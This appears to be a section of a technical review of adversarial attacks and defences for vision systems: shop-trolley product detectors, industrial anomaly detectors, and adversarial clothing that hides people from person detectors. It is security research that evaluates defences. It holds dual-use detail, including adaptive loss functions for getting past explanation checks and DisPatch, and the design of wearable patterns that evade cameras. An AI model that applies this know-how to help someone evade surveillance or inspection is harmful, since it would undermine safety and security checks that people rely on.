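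*X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) checks for attacks in a third setting, shops. A customer might stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the camera on a smart shopping trolley identifies the wine as milk. X-Detect identifies the product again in two other ways and raises an alarm if the answer differs from the detector's. It doesn't examine explanation maps, although its full title includes the word "explainable".

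Hofman and colleagues check for attacks on a shop's product detector in two ways. The first cuts the product out of its background and compares its visual details with ten reference pictures of each product. The second alters the scene several times, for example by blurring, sharpening or darkening it, and runs the original detector on each version. The shop's staff can see which details matched which reference picture, or how the label changed when the scene was altered. These explanations are meant to keep shops from accusing an honest customer because of an unexplained alarm.

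They made 17 patches, recorded 1,700 videos of attacks with a real trolley, and added as many ordinary ones. The table shows the version of X-Detect that combines its two methods by a vote, alongside SAC, Liu and colleagues' patch-removal method. The table counts only attacks that fooled the original detector.

| What the attacker knows about the detector | Attacks caught, X-Detect | False alarms, X-Detect | Attacks caught, SAC | False alarms, SAC |
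|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92% | 0% | 40% | 32% |
| Its structure | 88% | 0% | 37% | 38% |
| Only the type of algorithm | 85% | 0% | 39% | 32% |
| Nothing | 85% | 4% | 45% | 42% |

The paper's summary reports no false alarms, but the last row of the table shows 4%. Even so, X-Detect performed far better than SAC, which had done well in its inventors' digital tests. The patches were less reliable than the table might suggest. They fooled the detector in 80% of the attack videos when the attacker had full knowledge of it, but in only 28% when the attacker had none.

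All the attacks changed the product's label but kept a box around it. The tests did not cover attacks that make the box disappear, which is what someone trying to get past a security camera wants. X-Detect also benefits from having a single main object close to the camera and a catalogue of what it could be, here 20 products. These conditions also hold in a factory that inspects a fixed range of parts, but not in a car park.

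### Attacks that keep the explanation normal

An attacker who knows about an explanation check can add the check's score to the attack's objective, so that the search favours images with both the wrong label and an ordinary explanation. The check does not rule out such images. They can even occur by accident, as with the stained insulator shell, which the model mislabelled although its explanation map looked normal.

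*SAGE* (2021) describes an attack of roughly this kind on 1,800 images of surface defects. It changes the label and moves the region highlighted by LIME away from its original position, so that the explanation is convincing and the false label seems legitimate. The experiment did not test the attack against an automatic check with a threshold. Attackers can also use explanations directly to learn which parts of an input a model depends on. Sánchez Collado (2026) found this for several systems, including industrial vision, in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*.

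The record of other attack checks gives little reason for confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 paper that Fidel and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated all thirteen defences they re-examined. Neither the SHAP signatures nor Ko and Lim's autoencoders were tested against an attack designed to fool both the check and the classifier. Ko and Lim assumed an attacker who had full access to the classifier but used standard attacks and ignored the check.

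Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and remarked that they would not be easy, because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable and an attacker could not follow its gradient. This is weak protection. The attack on LGS described earlier got around the same problem by using an approximate gradient. In this case, the attacker may not even need an approximation. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds up the results. For a sum like this, if SHAP explains the raw class scores, the contribution of neuron i to class j has a simple formula:

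φᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ (aᵢ − āᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's output, āᵢ is its average over a set of reference images, and wᵢⱼ is the weight. The formula is differentiable, so an attacker could try to produce a normal signature by keeping the 64 neuron outputs within the usual range for the false label.

Defenders can reply that a second goal makes the attack harder. Jedi's adaptive patches lost much of their effect when their entropy was kept low. In X-Detect, patches that Hofman and colleagues designed to get past one half of the check still fooled the original detector in 99% or 89% of attempts, depending on the half. Patches designed to get past both halves fooled it in 53%, and the combined check caught 95% of those. Only about 3% of attempts would therefore have fooled both the detector and the check.

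Those figures come from a weakened version of the test. Hofman and colleagues relaxed some of X-Detect's settings because their search for an adaptive patch failed altogether with the real ones. The failed search shows only that one method did not find a patch, so their conclusion that evading X-Detect is impossible goes too far. The part of X-Detect that matches visual details is difficult for gradient-based methods to attack, and another method might do better.

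Adaptive attacks are a greater danger in a factory, where an intruder on the server could copy the explanation check along with the classifier. Someone holding a patch in front of a security camera probably does not know there is a check. The published results for these checks are therefore more relevant to security cameras, although most tests used digital attacks, which require access to the image files.

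### The cost of checking every image

A gradient saliency map needs one extra pass backwards through the network, which usually takes a little longer than the classification. Grad-CAM needs about the same amount of computation or less. LIME has to run the model again for every combination of hidden regions, so Makridis and colleagues trained a network to predict its results. Floreale and colleagues also compared their check with one that hides random parts of the image 10,000 times to measure whether an explanation is faithful. This check needed more computation but was less accurate overall, and in one case it sent 92% of the images for review.

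Their own check took about 0.4 seconds per image on a laptop processor, which is fast enough for drone photographs. The circuit-board line that DarwinAI monitored produced 5.7 million component images in a month, and checking them all at that speed would take 26 days of continuous processing. A graphics processor would be faster, but X-Detect still took about 0.4 seconds per video with one. Perales Gomez and colleagues found that calculating explanations made their check slower than an adversarially trained model, though still fast enough for real-time use on sensor data.

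False alarms are likely to cost more than computing time, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a factory inspects 100,000 images, of which 10 are attacked, and uses a check that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean images. It catches 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 attacks. It also raises 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.01

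An operator would investigate about a hundred false alarms for every attack, and after the first few hundred they might stop looking carefully. On the circuit-board line, the same false-alarm rate would produce 57,000 false alarms a month, about nine times the number of false rejects the inspection system seems to have produced.

The 99% and 1% in this example are also better than the published results support. If a check's scores for clean and attacked images both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.966 means that a threshold with 1% false alarms catches only about 60% of attacks. Fidel and colleagues reported high detection rates for most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would produce 5,000 false alarms in the example. Sim and Song's best accuracy was 93%, which would produce about 7,000 false alarms if their check errs equally often on clean and attacked images.

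For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. A small test cannot show that a check is this good. If n clean images produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even if all 1,700 of X-Detect's ordinary videos had passed without an alarm, a rate of 0.18%, or about 180 false alarms per 100,000 videos, would still be possible. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a factory would need to test about 30,000 clean images, collected under the lighting, dirt and wear of its own line, and get no false alarms.

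## Attacks on anomaly detectors trained on good products, 2024–2026

A factory with few examples of defects can still train an anomaly detector on images of good products. The detector can also catch kinds of defect it has never seen, such as the more than 70 types in MVTec AD's test images.

Training on good products also makes the detector hard to protect. The factory can use adversarial training against false rejects because it has plenty of images of good products to alter. Training against escapes would require altering images of defective products to look normal, and the factory has few or no images of defective products.

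Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tried adversarial training with good images alone. They used two anomaly detectors, FastFlow and CFA, and BTAD, a dataset showing three industrial products. The training lowered FastFlow's AUROC under attack from 11.7 to 4.9. It raised CFA's from 15.2 to 26.4, but lowered CFA's AUROC on clean images from 94.3 to 88.4. (These figures are AUROC multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50. All four results under attack are far worse than guessing.)

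### Pushing the score up or down

PGD needs only a small change to work on an anomaly detector:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · y · sign(∇ₓ A(xᵗ)) )

Here A(x) is the anomaly score, and y is +1 for a good product and −1 for a defective one. Each step raises the score of a good product, leading to a false reject, or lowers the score of a defective one, leading to an escape.

Researchers usually attack both good and defective parts, then calculate AUROC. Suppose a good part has an anomaly score of 0.2, a scratched one has a score of 0.6, and the attack can raise or lower any score by 0.25. The attack can then raise the good part's score to 0.45 and lower the scratched part's to 0.35, so the detector ranks the good part as more anomalous. If this happened with every pair of good and defective parts, AUROC would fall from 100 to 0.

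A real attacker might care only about getting the scratched part through. The good part's score would then stay at 0.2 and the scratched part's would drop to 0.35. The scratched part would pass a threshold of 0.4, but AUROC would still be 100. Attacked AUROC is therefore a harsh test of ranking, but it does not measure how many defective products would escape detection.

Cao and colleagues attacked five undefended detectors on all 15 categories of MVTec AD with ε = 2/255. The detectors' average AUROCs fell from between 85.4 and 99.2 on clean images to between 0 and 2.3 under attack. Adding random noise to the training images did not help, presumably because random noise is much weaker than an attack of the same size. FastFlow and CFA trained this way had average AUROCs of 0.45 and 2.7 under attack on four of the categories.

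### Repairing the product and comparing

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. A factory could add noise to each incoming image, have the model remove it in the hope of removing any attack too, and pass the result to an ordinary anomaly detector. Cao and colleagues tried this with the detector CFA. Most of the attack survived when they added a little noise, and when they added more, the model began to remove the defects as well. After 100 noise steps, CFA's average AUROC on clean MVTec AD images had dropped from 99.2 to 78.7, and its AUROC on attacked images was still barely above chance.

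Their own method, AdvRAD, makes use of this unwanted repair. The diffusion model itself becomes the anomaly detector, and the score measures how much the image changes when the model repairs it. AdvRAD first mixes the image x with random noise z:

x_k = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

The number a shrinks as the number of noise steps, k, increases. The model then estimates the noise, giving ẑ, and subtracts it in one go:

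x̃ = (x_k − √(1 − a) · ẑ) / √a

A perfect estimate would return the original image, including the scratch. But the model was trained only on good products, so it treats part of the scratch as noise and produces an image closer to that of an undamaged product. AdvRAD compares this image, x̃, with the original, x, at four resolutions, averages the squared differences, and subtracts the differences that are normal for good products. The anomaly score is the largest remaining difference at any point.

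Cao and colleagues used 100 of a possible 1,000 noise steps. With the standard settings for this kind of model, the added noise is about 20 times as large as the biggest change the attack can make to a pixel. The attack also has little effect on the comparison unless it influences the repair. If a scratch differs from the repaired surface by 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, its squared difference is 0.09. Changing the scratched pixels by 2/255 lowers this only to about 0.085.

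A PGD attack at 2/255 lowered AdvRAD's average AUROC on MVTec AD from 93.9 to 81.1, but AUROC fell below chance for pills (from 94.4 to 39.0) and cables (from 79.2 to 38.9). AdvRAD did well on the four types of circuit board in VisA, where its AUROC under attack ranged from 87.6 to 97.6.

Plain PGD is also a weak test of AdvRAD, because the detector adds different noise each time, which changes the gradient. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise, a version of the expectation over transformation that Thys and colleagues used for printed patches. With 20 draws, this lowered AdvRAD's average on VisA from 81.3 to 73.9. Cao and colleagues ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, on four MVTec AD categories. The version of AutoAttack that allows for randomness lowered AdvRAD's average on these categories to 75.6, compared with 96.9 under PGD at the same strength.

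A version of AdvRAD that averages its score over many noisy copies of the image also has a guaranteed AUROC against changes up to a set size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all colour values. For changes of up to 0.2, the guaranteed AUROC was 98.2 for grids and 91.7 for toothbrushes, but only 12.4 for bottles. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so an attack that changes each of them by 2/255 has a size of about 3.5, or 17 times the guaranteed limit. The guarantee would cover changing about 2,600 of the values by one brightness level.

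### One category, from clean to attacked to defended

The test set for the toothbrush category of MVTec AD has 12 good brushes and 30 defective ones, which makes 360 pairs of one good and one defective brush. AUROC is the percentage of these pairs in which the detector gives the defective brush the higher anomaly score.

On unattacked images, CFA ranks all 360 pairs of one good and one defective brush correctly. After PGD at 2/255, it scores every defective brush as more normal than every good one. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model first raises its AUROC under attack to 50.6 at best (about 182 pairs), roughly what guessing would achieve, and lowers its AUROC on unattacked images to 87.5.

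AdvRAD correctly ranks all 360 pairs of good and defective brushes on clean images and 345 under PGD, an AUROC of 95.8. Standard AutoAttack reduces this to 265 pairs (73.6), and the version that allows for randomness in the defence reduces it to 237 (65.8). The defence still helps, but this last attack leaves more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Small differences between methods in this category mean little because there are so few brushes. A single good brush whose score rises above those of all the defective ones reverses 30 pairs and lowers the AUROC by 8.3 points.

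### Making defects out of good products

The other two defences use adversarial training and create the missing images of defects artificially. Software makes these images, called pseudo-anomalies, by distorting photographs of good products.

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) presents COBRA, a method that applies at least two random distortions to each good image, such as shuffling its quarters, erasing a rectangle or pasting a piece of the image somewhere else. Some results may still look like good products, as a rotated screw does, so COBRA estimates how likely each result would be among the good training images and distorts it again unless it falls among the least likely 5%.

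The training uses a contrastive loss, which teaches a network to place similar images close together. The usual version pulls together two lightly altered copies of the same image and pushes every other image away, including images of other good products, which an anomaly detector should keep close. When the loss wrongly separates two images from the same group, Mirzaei and colleagues call them a "spurious negative pair".

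Their solution is to put extra weight on a pair that certainly belongs apart, a good image and its own distorted version:

L = −log [ (e^(s(x₁, x₂)/t) − e^(s(x₁, x̂)/t)) / Σₖ e^(s(x₁, xₖ)/t) ]

Here s is the similarity between the network's representations of two images, x₁ and x₂ are the lightly altered copies, x̂ is the distorted version, and t is a constant. The sum runs over x₂ and all the images that the loss pushes away. The usual loss is the same but without the second term in the numerator.

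Suppose t = 0.5, the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, and the sum stays fixed at 20. If the distorted version has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is −log[(6.05 − 2.72)/20] = 1.79. If training lowers that similarity to −0.5, the loss falls to 1.26. Moving good products and their distorted versions apart therefore reduces the loss. The spurious pairs remain in the sum, so the new loss outweighs their effect but does not remove it.

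COBRA also learns to classify images as good or distorted, and trains on attacked versions of both. It bases a new product's anomaly score on how closely its image resembles the most similar good training image. The table shows what each part contributes on MVTec AD under PGD attacks at 2/255.

| Version of COBRA | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No pseudo-anomalies | 57.6 | 10.8 |
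| Pseudo-anomalies made only by cutting and pasting | 86.2 | 70.8 |
| All distortions, usual contrastive loss only | 76.4 | 58.7 |
| All distortions, new contrastive loss only | 83.7 | 68.2 |
| All distortions, new loss and classification | 89.1 | 75.1 |

The new loss adds 9.5 points under attack, but the pseudo-anomalies matter far more. Simply moving a piece of the image to another place, an existing technique, achieves most of the improvement on its own. Adversarial training is just as necessary, since without it the same system scored 95.2 on clean images but 5.8 under attack.

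### Marking where the defect is

An operator also wants to know where a defect is, and an attack can hide the location or move it. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, address both problems. (The patches in the name are small squares of the image, called tiles here to avoid confusion with adversarial patches.)

PatchGuard places its pseudo-anomalies more carefully than COBRA. It runs Grad-CAM on a good image and several lightly altered copies, then multiplies the maps together so that only areas strong in all of them remain. These areas are usually on the product, not the background. PatchGuard picks a point there and distorts a rectangle around it, with sides 5% to 30% of the image's width and height. Because it makes the changes itself, it can label the exact pixels for training.

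The detector is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into tiles and processes each one using information from the others. Here the tiles form a 16 × 16 grid, and the detector gives each of the 256 tiles an anomaly score. Together, the scores map the defect, and the average of the five highest is the score for the whole image.

Nafez and colleagues noticed that attacks did less damage to images in which each tile drew on many others, so they added a term to the loss that encourages this. The weights that a tile gives to all 256 tiles add up to 1, and the term rewards raising weights that are below 1/256. Their mathematical argument for why this should work gives an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, but proving resistance would require a lower limit.

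Their experiments are better evidence. With perturbations of 8/255 on MVTec AD, the complete system had a detection AUROC of 71.1 under attack. Without the extra term, this fell to 60.7. Replacing the transformer with ResNet-50, an older type of network, lowered it to 27.6 but did not change the result on clean images.

### What the gains of 53.2% and 68.5% mean

The summary of *PatchGuard* reports improvements of 53.2% in detection and 68.5% in localisation. These are differences in AUROC points, not percentage increases, and are based on averages over eight datasets under PGD at 8/255. Two of the datasets contain medical scans.

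For detection, PatchGuard averaged 74.1, which was 53.2 points above the best earlier method, RODEO, at 20.9. Most of RODEO's average came from its scores on medical scans. On the six non-medical datasets, RODEO averaged about 7, and the strongest competitor was GeneralAD, at about 13. PatchGuard averaged about 70 on these, so its lead on industrial images was about 57 points, slightly larger than its overall lead.

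The 68.5-point figure for localisation is the difference between PatchGuard's 81.1 and GeneralAD's 12.6. GLAD scored 13.6, so PatchGuard's lead over the best competitor was 67.5 points. The paper also links the 68.5 to MVTec AD alone, but its own results for that dataset show a lead of 58.5.

None of the competing methods in the localisation comparison had used adversarial training, which makes them easy to beat. Nafez and colleagues retrained six of them with it for a separate comparison. The best of the six then scored 21.8 for localisation on MVTec AD, against 73.8 for PatchGuard, reducing PatchGuard's lead to 52 points.

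The size of the gains also depends on how badly the competing methods performed. PatchGuard beat random guessing by only about 24 points in detection and 31 in localisation.

### The three defences at the same strength

PatchGuard's main results cannot be compared with the others because it was tested against an attack four times as strong. Nafez and colleagues also trained and tested a version at 2/255, which can be compared with the others on MVTec AD.

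| Anomaly detector | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC, PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CFA, undefended | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| AdvRAD | 93.9 | 81.1 |
| COBRA | 89.1 | 75.1 |
| PatchGuard | 90.1 | 80.3 |

AdvRAD's small lead over PatchGuard is probably not real. Stronger attacks lowered AdvRAD's score by about 21 points on the four categories where Cao and colleagues tried them. COBRA's score barely fell when Mirzaei and colleagues replaced PGD with other strong attacks, and its lowest result was 74.8. PatchGuard was similarly stable in its tests at 8/255. COBRA and PatchGuard are adversarially trained and have no randomness to interfere with an attack, and both papers ran PGD for 1,000 steps.

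Some of the figures are still unreliable. COBRA's AUROC for carpets rises from 60.7 on clean images to 84.9 under attack, and the 8/255 version of PatchGuard goes from 71.8 to 79.6 on capsules. An attack should never improve the result, because the attacker could leave the images unchanged. Either the attack was weak in these categories or the figures are wrong. Capping COBRA's carpet result at 60.7 lowers its average only from 75.1 to 73.5, so the effect on the comparison is small, but if the attack was weak in one category, it may have been weak in others.

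All three defences also make inspection less accurate when there is no attack. CFA ranks fewer than 1% of pairs wrongly on clean MVTec AD images, while PatchGuard's 2/255 version ranks about 10% wrongly. The loss varies by product. At 8/255, PatchGuard's clean AUROC was 100 for toothbrushes but 55.4 for screws, which is hardly better than guessing. AdvRAD scored 99.3 on screws, so a factory would have to test the defences on its own product before choosing one.

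### Lamps, stickers and attackers without the model

The attacks in these comparisons all alter image files. An attacker who can reach the product itself can cause a false reject with a scratch or a sticker, so they don't need an adversarial example. Causing an escape is much harder because the attacker would have to cover the defect with something that looks like an undamaged surface. A printed pattern that lowers the anomaly score might exist, but none of the three papers includes a search for one.

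The main tests of COBRA and AdvRAD also do not vary the lighting. A lamp that dims by 5% can darken a pixel by 13 of the 256 brightness levels, far more than the two levels used in those tests. Dimming does not target the detector's weak points, so it may do less harm than the size of the change suggests. Still, a factory cannot tell from these results how many false rejects a defended detector would produce as its lamps age.

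Few studies consider attackers without access to the model. Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA against one black-box attack, which lowered its AUROC on MVTec AD from 89.1 to 83.4. AutoAttack also includes a method that works without gradients. In attacks of this kind, the attacker normally needs to see the anomaly score after each attempt, but someone watching a production line sees only whether a product passes.

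A transfer attack would avoid that problem. Many anomaly detectors rely on publicly available networks, so an attacker could guess which one a factory uses and build a substitute detector. The training images would be easy to get because good examples of the product are sold in shops.

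## Patterned clothing and the retesting of defences, 2022–2026

Most early defences for person detectors rely on the attack covering only a small part of the image and having a clear edge. SAC looks for squares, Jedi repaints a suspicious region using the pixels around it, and DetectorGuard's main guarantee applies to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. Adversarial clothing breaks this assumption because the pattern covers most of the body, so a defence that blanks out the whole pattern also blanks out most of the person.

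### From a patch to a whole outfit

A patch on the chest stops working when the wearer turns away. Printing copies of it all over a shirt doesn't solve the problem, because the camera may then film half of one copy beside half of another. AdvTexture, a pattern from 2022, works wherever the tailor cuts the cloth. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the training takes random crops from a pattern whose opposite edges join up. This amounts to shifting the pattern by random distances a and b:

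p′(i, j) = p((i + a) mod h, (j + b) mod w)

p(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j of a pattern h pixels high and w pixels wide. The "mod" makes pixels shifted past one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

When Cheng and colleagues used shifted crops instead of the whole pattern, the detector's AP under the Thys patch rose from 18.6 to 81.9, so the attack almost stopped working. Under AdvTexture, AP rose only from 26.0 to 36.9. But AdvTexture still needed a clear view. When the simulation hid three-tenths of the pattern, as a bag or folded arms might, AP reached 86.9. Cheng and colleagues reduced this weakness by erasing random blocks of their own pattern during training, so that each part had to work without the others. With three-tenths of their repeating version hidden, AP was 49.3.

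Training on flat pictures leaves out sleeves, sides and backs. AdvCaT, a pattern from 2023, was instead trained on a 3D model of a person. The software dresses the model in the pattern, renders it from different angles against background photographs, and simulates wrinkles with the thin plate splines that Xu and colleagues had used. The pattern resembles ordinary camouflage, so a guard may not find it suspicious.

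*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) also lists wearable attacks on infrared cameras, so switching to a thermal camera does not necessarily remove the threat.

### A dog on a T-shirt

In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) made adversarial clothing inconspicuous with a "dynamic adversarial patch" that looks like a picture someone might choose to wear, such as a dog. The patch is only 20.5 × 21.5 cm. The training rewards both similarity to a chosen photograph and a low detection score.

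It also simulates creases. The software picks a point on the patch and a short vector v, which sets the direction and size of the crease, then moves every pixel by

displacement = v · (1 − d²/(w² + h²))

where d is the pixel's distance from the line of the crease, and w and h are the width and height of the patch. On a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, a pixel on the line moves by the full length of v, and one 50 pixels away still moves by 87.5% of it. A single crease of this kind is closer to a gentle squeeze than a sharp fold, though the software can combine several.

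Guesmi and colleagues report a success rate of 82.28% in digital tests and 65% in physical ones. The difference does not show how much of the effect is lost in printing and wearing the shirt, because the two tests used different measures and different detectors. The digital figure is 100 minus the YOLOv7 detector's AP of 17.72, not the share of people who escaped detection. The physical figure comes from running YOLOv3-tiny on video of one person about three metres from the camera. By the digital measure, the attack on YOLOv3-tiny scored 93.46%.

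The patch seems to cope well with distortion. Simulated creases, noise and rotation raised YOLOv3-tiny's AP only from 6.54 to 15.44, compared with a rise from 10.02 to 69.20 for an earlier naturalistic patch. However, Guesmi and colleagues report the same two figures for a larger and a smaller patch in another test, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the distortions. In that test, halving the width of the larger patch raised AP to 58.98, which shows how strongly these attacks depend on size.

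### One and a half times the usual size

Defences had mostly been tested on patches of one standard size, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this gave a false sense of security. They began with FNC, a defence that limits the strength of signals inside the network and assumes nothing about patch size. They lengthened the patch's sides in steps, from the usual fifth of the diagonal of the box around the person to three-tenths. For a person three times as tall as they are wide, this enlarges the patch from 13% of the box's area to 30%.

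At the usual patch size, FNC raised the AP of Faster R-CNN on INRIA images from 37.3 to at least 53, even when the patch was adaptive. As the patch grew, AP with FNC stayed above 60 against patches made for the undefended detector. Against adaptive patches, AP dropped quickly, and at 1.5 times the usual size FNC gave no significant advantage over having no defence.

In the simplified network used earlier to explain FNC, a patch covering three positions in ten also hid the person despite the clipping. Clipping limits the damage at each position, but small amounts of damage across a large pattern can add up.

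Few people could carry a board that large past a camera without attracting attention. A shirt and trousers have even more room for a pattern and look far less odd.

### Nine defences and four outfits

Zhang and colleagues used the 3D method from AdvCaT but dropped the requirement that the pattern resemble camouflage, so the software could choose the colour of every pixel. They placed the dressed figure in front of 376 background photographs for training and 130 others for testing. Because a printed pattern never sits on the body exactly as planned, they made the training pattern 10% larger in each direction than needed and cropped it at a random position at each step. Patterns trained without this random cropping lost much more of their effect when slightly out of place.

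In digital tests, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52 when the figure wore a random pattern and 0.03 when it wore the adversarial one. For a second detector, FCOS, AP fell from 63.67 to 0.05. With any of the nine defences added, AP was still below 7 on both detectors. The pattern made for the undefended detector defeated seven of the defences, but defeating the other two, adversarial training and FNC, required patterns designed against them.

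For the physical test, the team made four outfits, each a shirt and trousers. One was trained against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against the adversarially trained version and one against the version with FNC. The fourth, called the ensemble outfit, was trained against all three together. Two actors wore each outfit and turned in a circle four metres from the camera. An attack counted as successful in a frame if no "person" box had both a confidence above 0.5 and an intersection over union above 0.5 with the true box.

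The table shows results for Faster R-CNN. IDBD (2020) is the only one of the nine defences not described earlier. It searches for high-entropy regions, then checks them for sharp changes in brightness.

| Defence | AP, random pattern (digital) | AP, ensemble pattern (digital) | ASR, outfit for the undefended detector (physical) | ASR, ensemble outfit (physical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 0.2 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
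| Adversarial training | 93.7 | 11.1 | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 89.1 | 3.7 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 89.2 | 1.2 | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 88.3 | 0.8 | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| SAC | 48.5 | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| APE | 88.3 | 0.4 | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| UDF | 73.3 | 1.7 | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 88.7 | 17.2 | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The last column shows the paper's main result, that one set of clothes hid the wearer in 96% of frames without a defence and in at least 64.84% with any of the nine defences. In the previous column, the outfit made for the undefended detector hid the wearer from the adversarially trained detector in only 5.5% of frames, and LGS and IDBD also kept the figure below 30%. An attacker who doesn't allow for a defence can therefore still fail, even with a full outfit.

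### Why the defences failed

Zhang and colleagues don't analyse every failure, but their results suggest several reasons. With SAC or NAPGuard, ASR was exactly the same as for the undefended detector on all four outfits, probably because both defences were trained on bounded patches and found none to remove. Finding the pattern might not have helped either. In digital tests with the random pattern, SAC lowered AP from 88.5 to 48.5, presumably because blacking out parts of the clothes also hid the person.

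Jedi has a similar problem when it repaints a full outfit, because most of the pixels it could use show only background. It had the best digital result against the ensemble pattern but ranked fifth in the physical test. Zhang and colleagues attribute its digital success to unrealistic rendering.

LGS and IDBD detect fine detail. They worked fairly well against the outfit designed for the undefended detector, but the outfit designed for the adversarially trained detector still hid the wearer in 79% of frames with LGS and 51% with IDBD. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, so a pattern that fools such a network probably relies on larger, smoother shapes, which would leave less fine detail for LGS and IDBD to detect. This would also explain how the ensemble outfit worked despite both defences, although neither was part of its training.

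FNC and APE both limit unusually strong signals, which helps little when the pattern affects most of the body. The ensemble outfit was even slightly more effective with FNC than with no defence. UDF's border, which its inventors trained against a patch, did little against clothing, even when the pattern was not designed to counter it.

Adversarial training was the most effective defence tested, although it had prepared the detector only for small pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues designed an outfit using this exact detector, and it still hid the wearer in 77% of frames. They didn't test the outfit on a second detector trained in the same way, so an operator who keeps an adversarially trained model secret might be better protected than these results suggest.

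### How far the clothing results reach

Every outfit was a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015. Zhang and colleagues used FCOS, from 2019, only in the digital tests. They did not test whether an outfit made for one detector would fool the other, or try any outfit on a newer model.

The physical evidence is also thin. All the success rates are multiples of 1/128, so each appears to come from 128 video frames, split between two actors, both 178–188 cm tall. Neighbouring frames of someone turning around are very similar, so they provide less information than 128 separate photographs would. There was no outfit with a random pattern for comparison, so the figures don't show how often each system would have missed the actors anyway.

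The definition of success also favours the attacker. An attack counts as a full success if the detector draws a box around only the wearer's bare head, whereas Wu and colleagues would have recorded a partial success. Even by this definition, the adversarially trained detector found the wearer of the ensemble outfit in 45 of the 128 frames.

The clothes worked best from the front, where the attack success rate was above 80% against every defence. They worked worst from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. At greater distances, the success rate averaged over all angles fell for most defences but rose for adversarial training, probably because the adversarially trained detector is worse at detecting people who appear small. The average stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance tested, but the headline figure of 64.84% applies only at four metres.

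### Redrawing the whole picture

A defence that makes no assumption about the size or shape of an attack might do better. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *DISPATCH*. It redraws the image with a diffusion model, the kind of network AdvRAD uses to repair pictures of products. They released it about a month before the clothing study, so it was not a response to that study.

DisPatch divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 squares. In one pass, the model removes the white squares and fills them in using the black ones as a guide. In another, it does the reverse. Joining the new squares gives a completely redrawn image. DisPatch then measures how much each pixel has changed:

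D = ‖I − Ĩ‖

I is the pixel's original colour and Ĩ is its new one. After smoothing these differences, DisPatch uses k-means to sort the pixels into those that changed a lot and those that changed little, and replaces only those that changed a lot with their redrawn versions. K-means always produces two groups, so DisPatch also replaces parts of clean images, but this does little harm because the new content resembles the old.

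Ma and colleagues tested three detectors on INRIA images with three attacks. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN, with Jedi and PAD for comparison. PAD, a 2024 defence, finds patches partly by how differently they compress from the rest of the image.

| Attack | No defence | Jedi | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Thys patch | 51.0 | 84.2 | 91.4 | 93.2 |
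| Naturalistic patch | 71.3 | 77.7 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| AdvTexture | 59.8 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 81.8 |

DisPatch averaged 89.3 across all attacks and detectors, compared with 87.2 for PAD and 68.6 with no defence. ObjectSeeker, the certified defence that assumes a single patch, made detection worse because most of the images contained several patches. With Faster R-CNN, it lowered AP under the Thys patch from 51.0 to 18.4.

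The clothing pattern, AdvTexture, was the only attack in the table on which DisPatch did worse than both Jedi and PAD. Ma and colleagues tested it as a square pasted onto each person, not as clothing, with sides a quarter as long as the diagonal of the person's box. The undefended detector still had an AP of 59.8, whereas a full outfit brought AP down to 0.03 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On a full outfit, a missing checkerboard square would often be surrounded by the adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model might fill the gap with something similar.

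Ma and colleagues also enlarged the Thys patch to 1.5 times its usual size. YOLOv3's AP fell below 10 without a defence but stayed above 60 with DisPatch. These patches were not adaptive, however. FNC had also kept AP above 60 against non-adaptive patches of that size, so the result does not show that DisPatch succeeds where FNC failed.

They did test adaptive patches at the usual size, using the loss

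L = L_attack + α · L_DisPatch

The first term rewards a patch for hiding the person, and the second for changing as little as possible when DisPatch redraws it. As α increased, the patch became better at avoiding replacement but worse at fooling the detector. With α = 0.5, the AP of an undefended YOLOv3 rose from 49.8 to 76.1, and the AP with DisPatch was 90.8.

This adaptive attack is not a very demanding test, because it tries to stop DisPatch from replacing the patch. An attacker could instead use an approximate gradient, as Naseer and colleagues did against LGS, to find a pattern that still hides the person after DisPatch has processed the image. The tests also used only YOLOv3 and two kinds of patch, neither of them AdvTexture.

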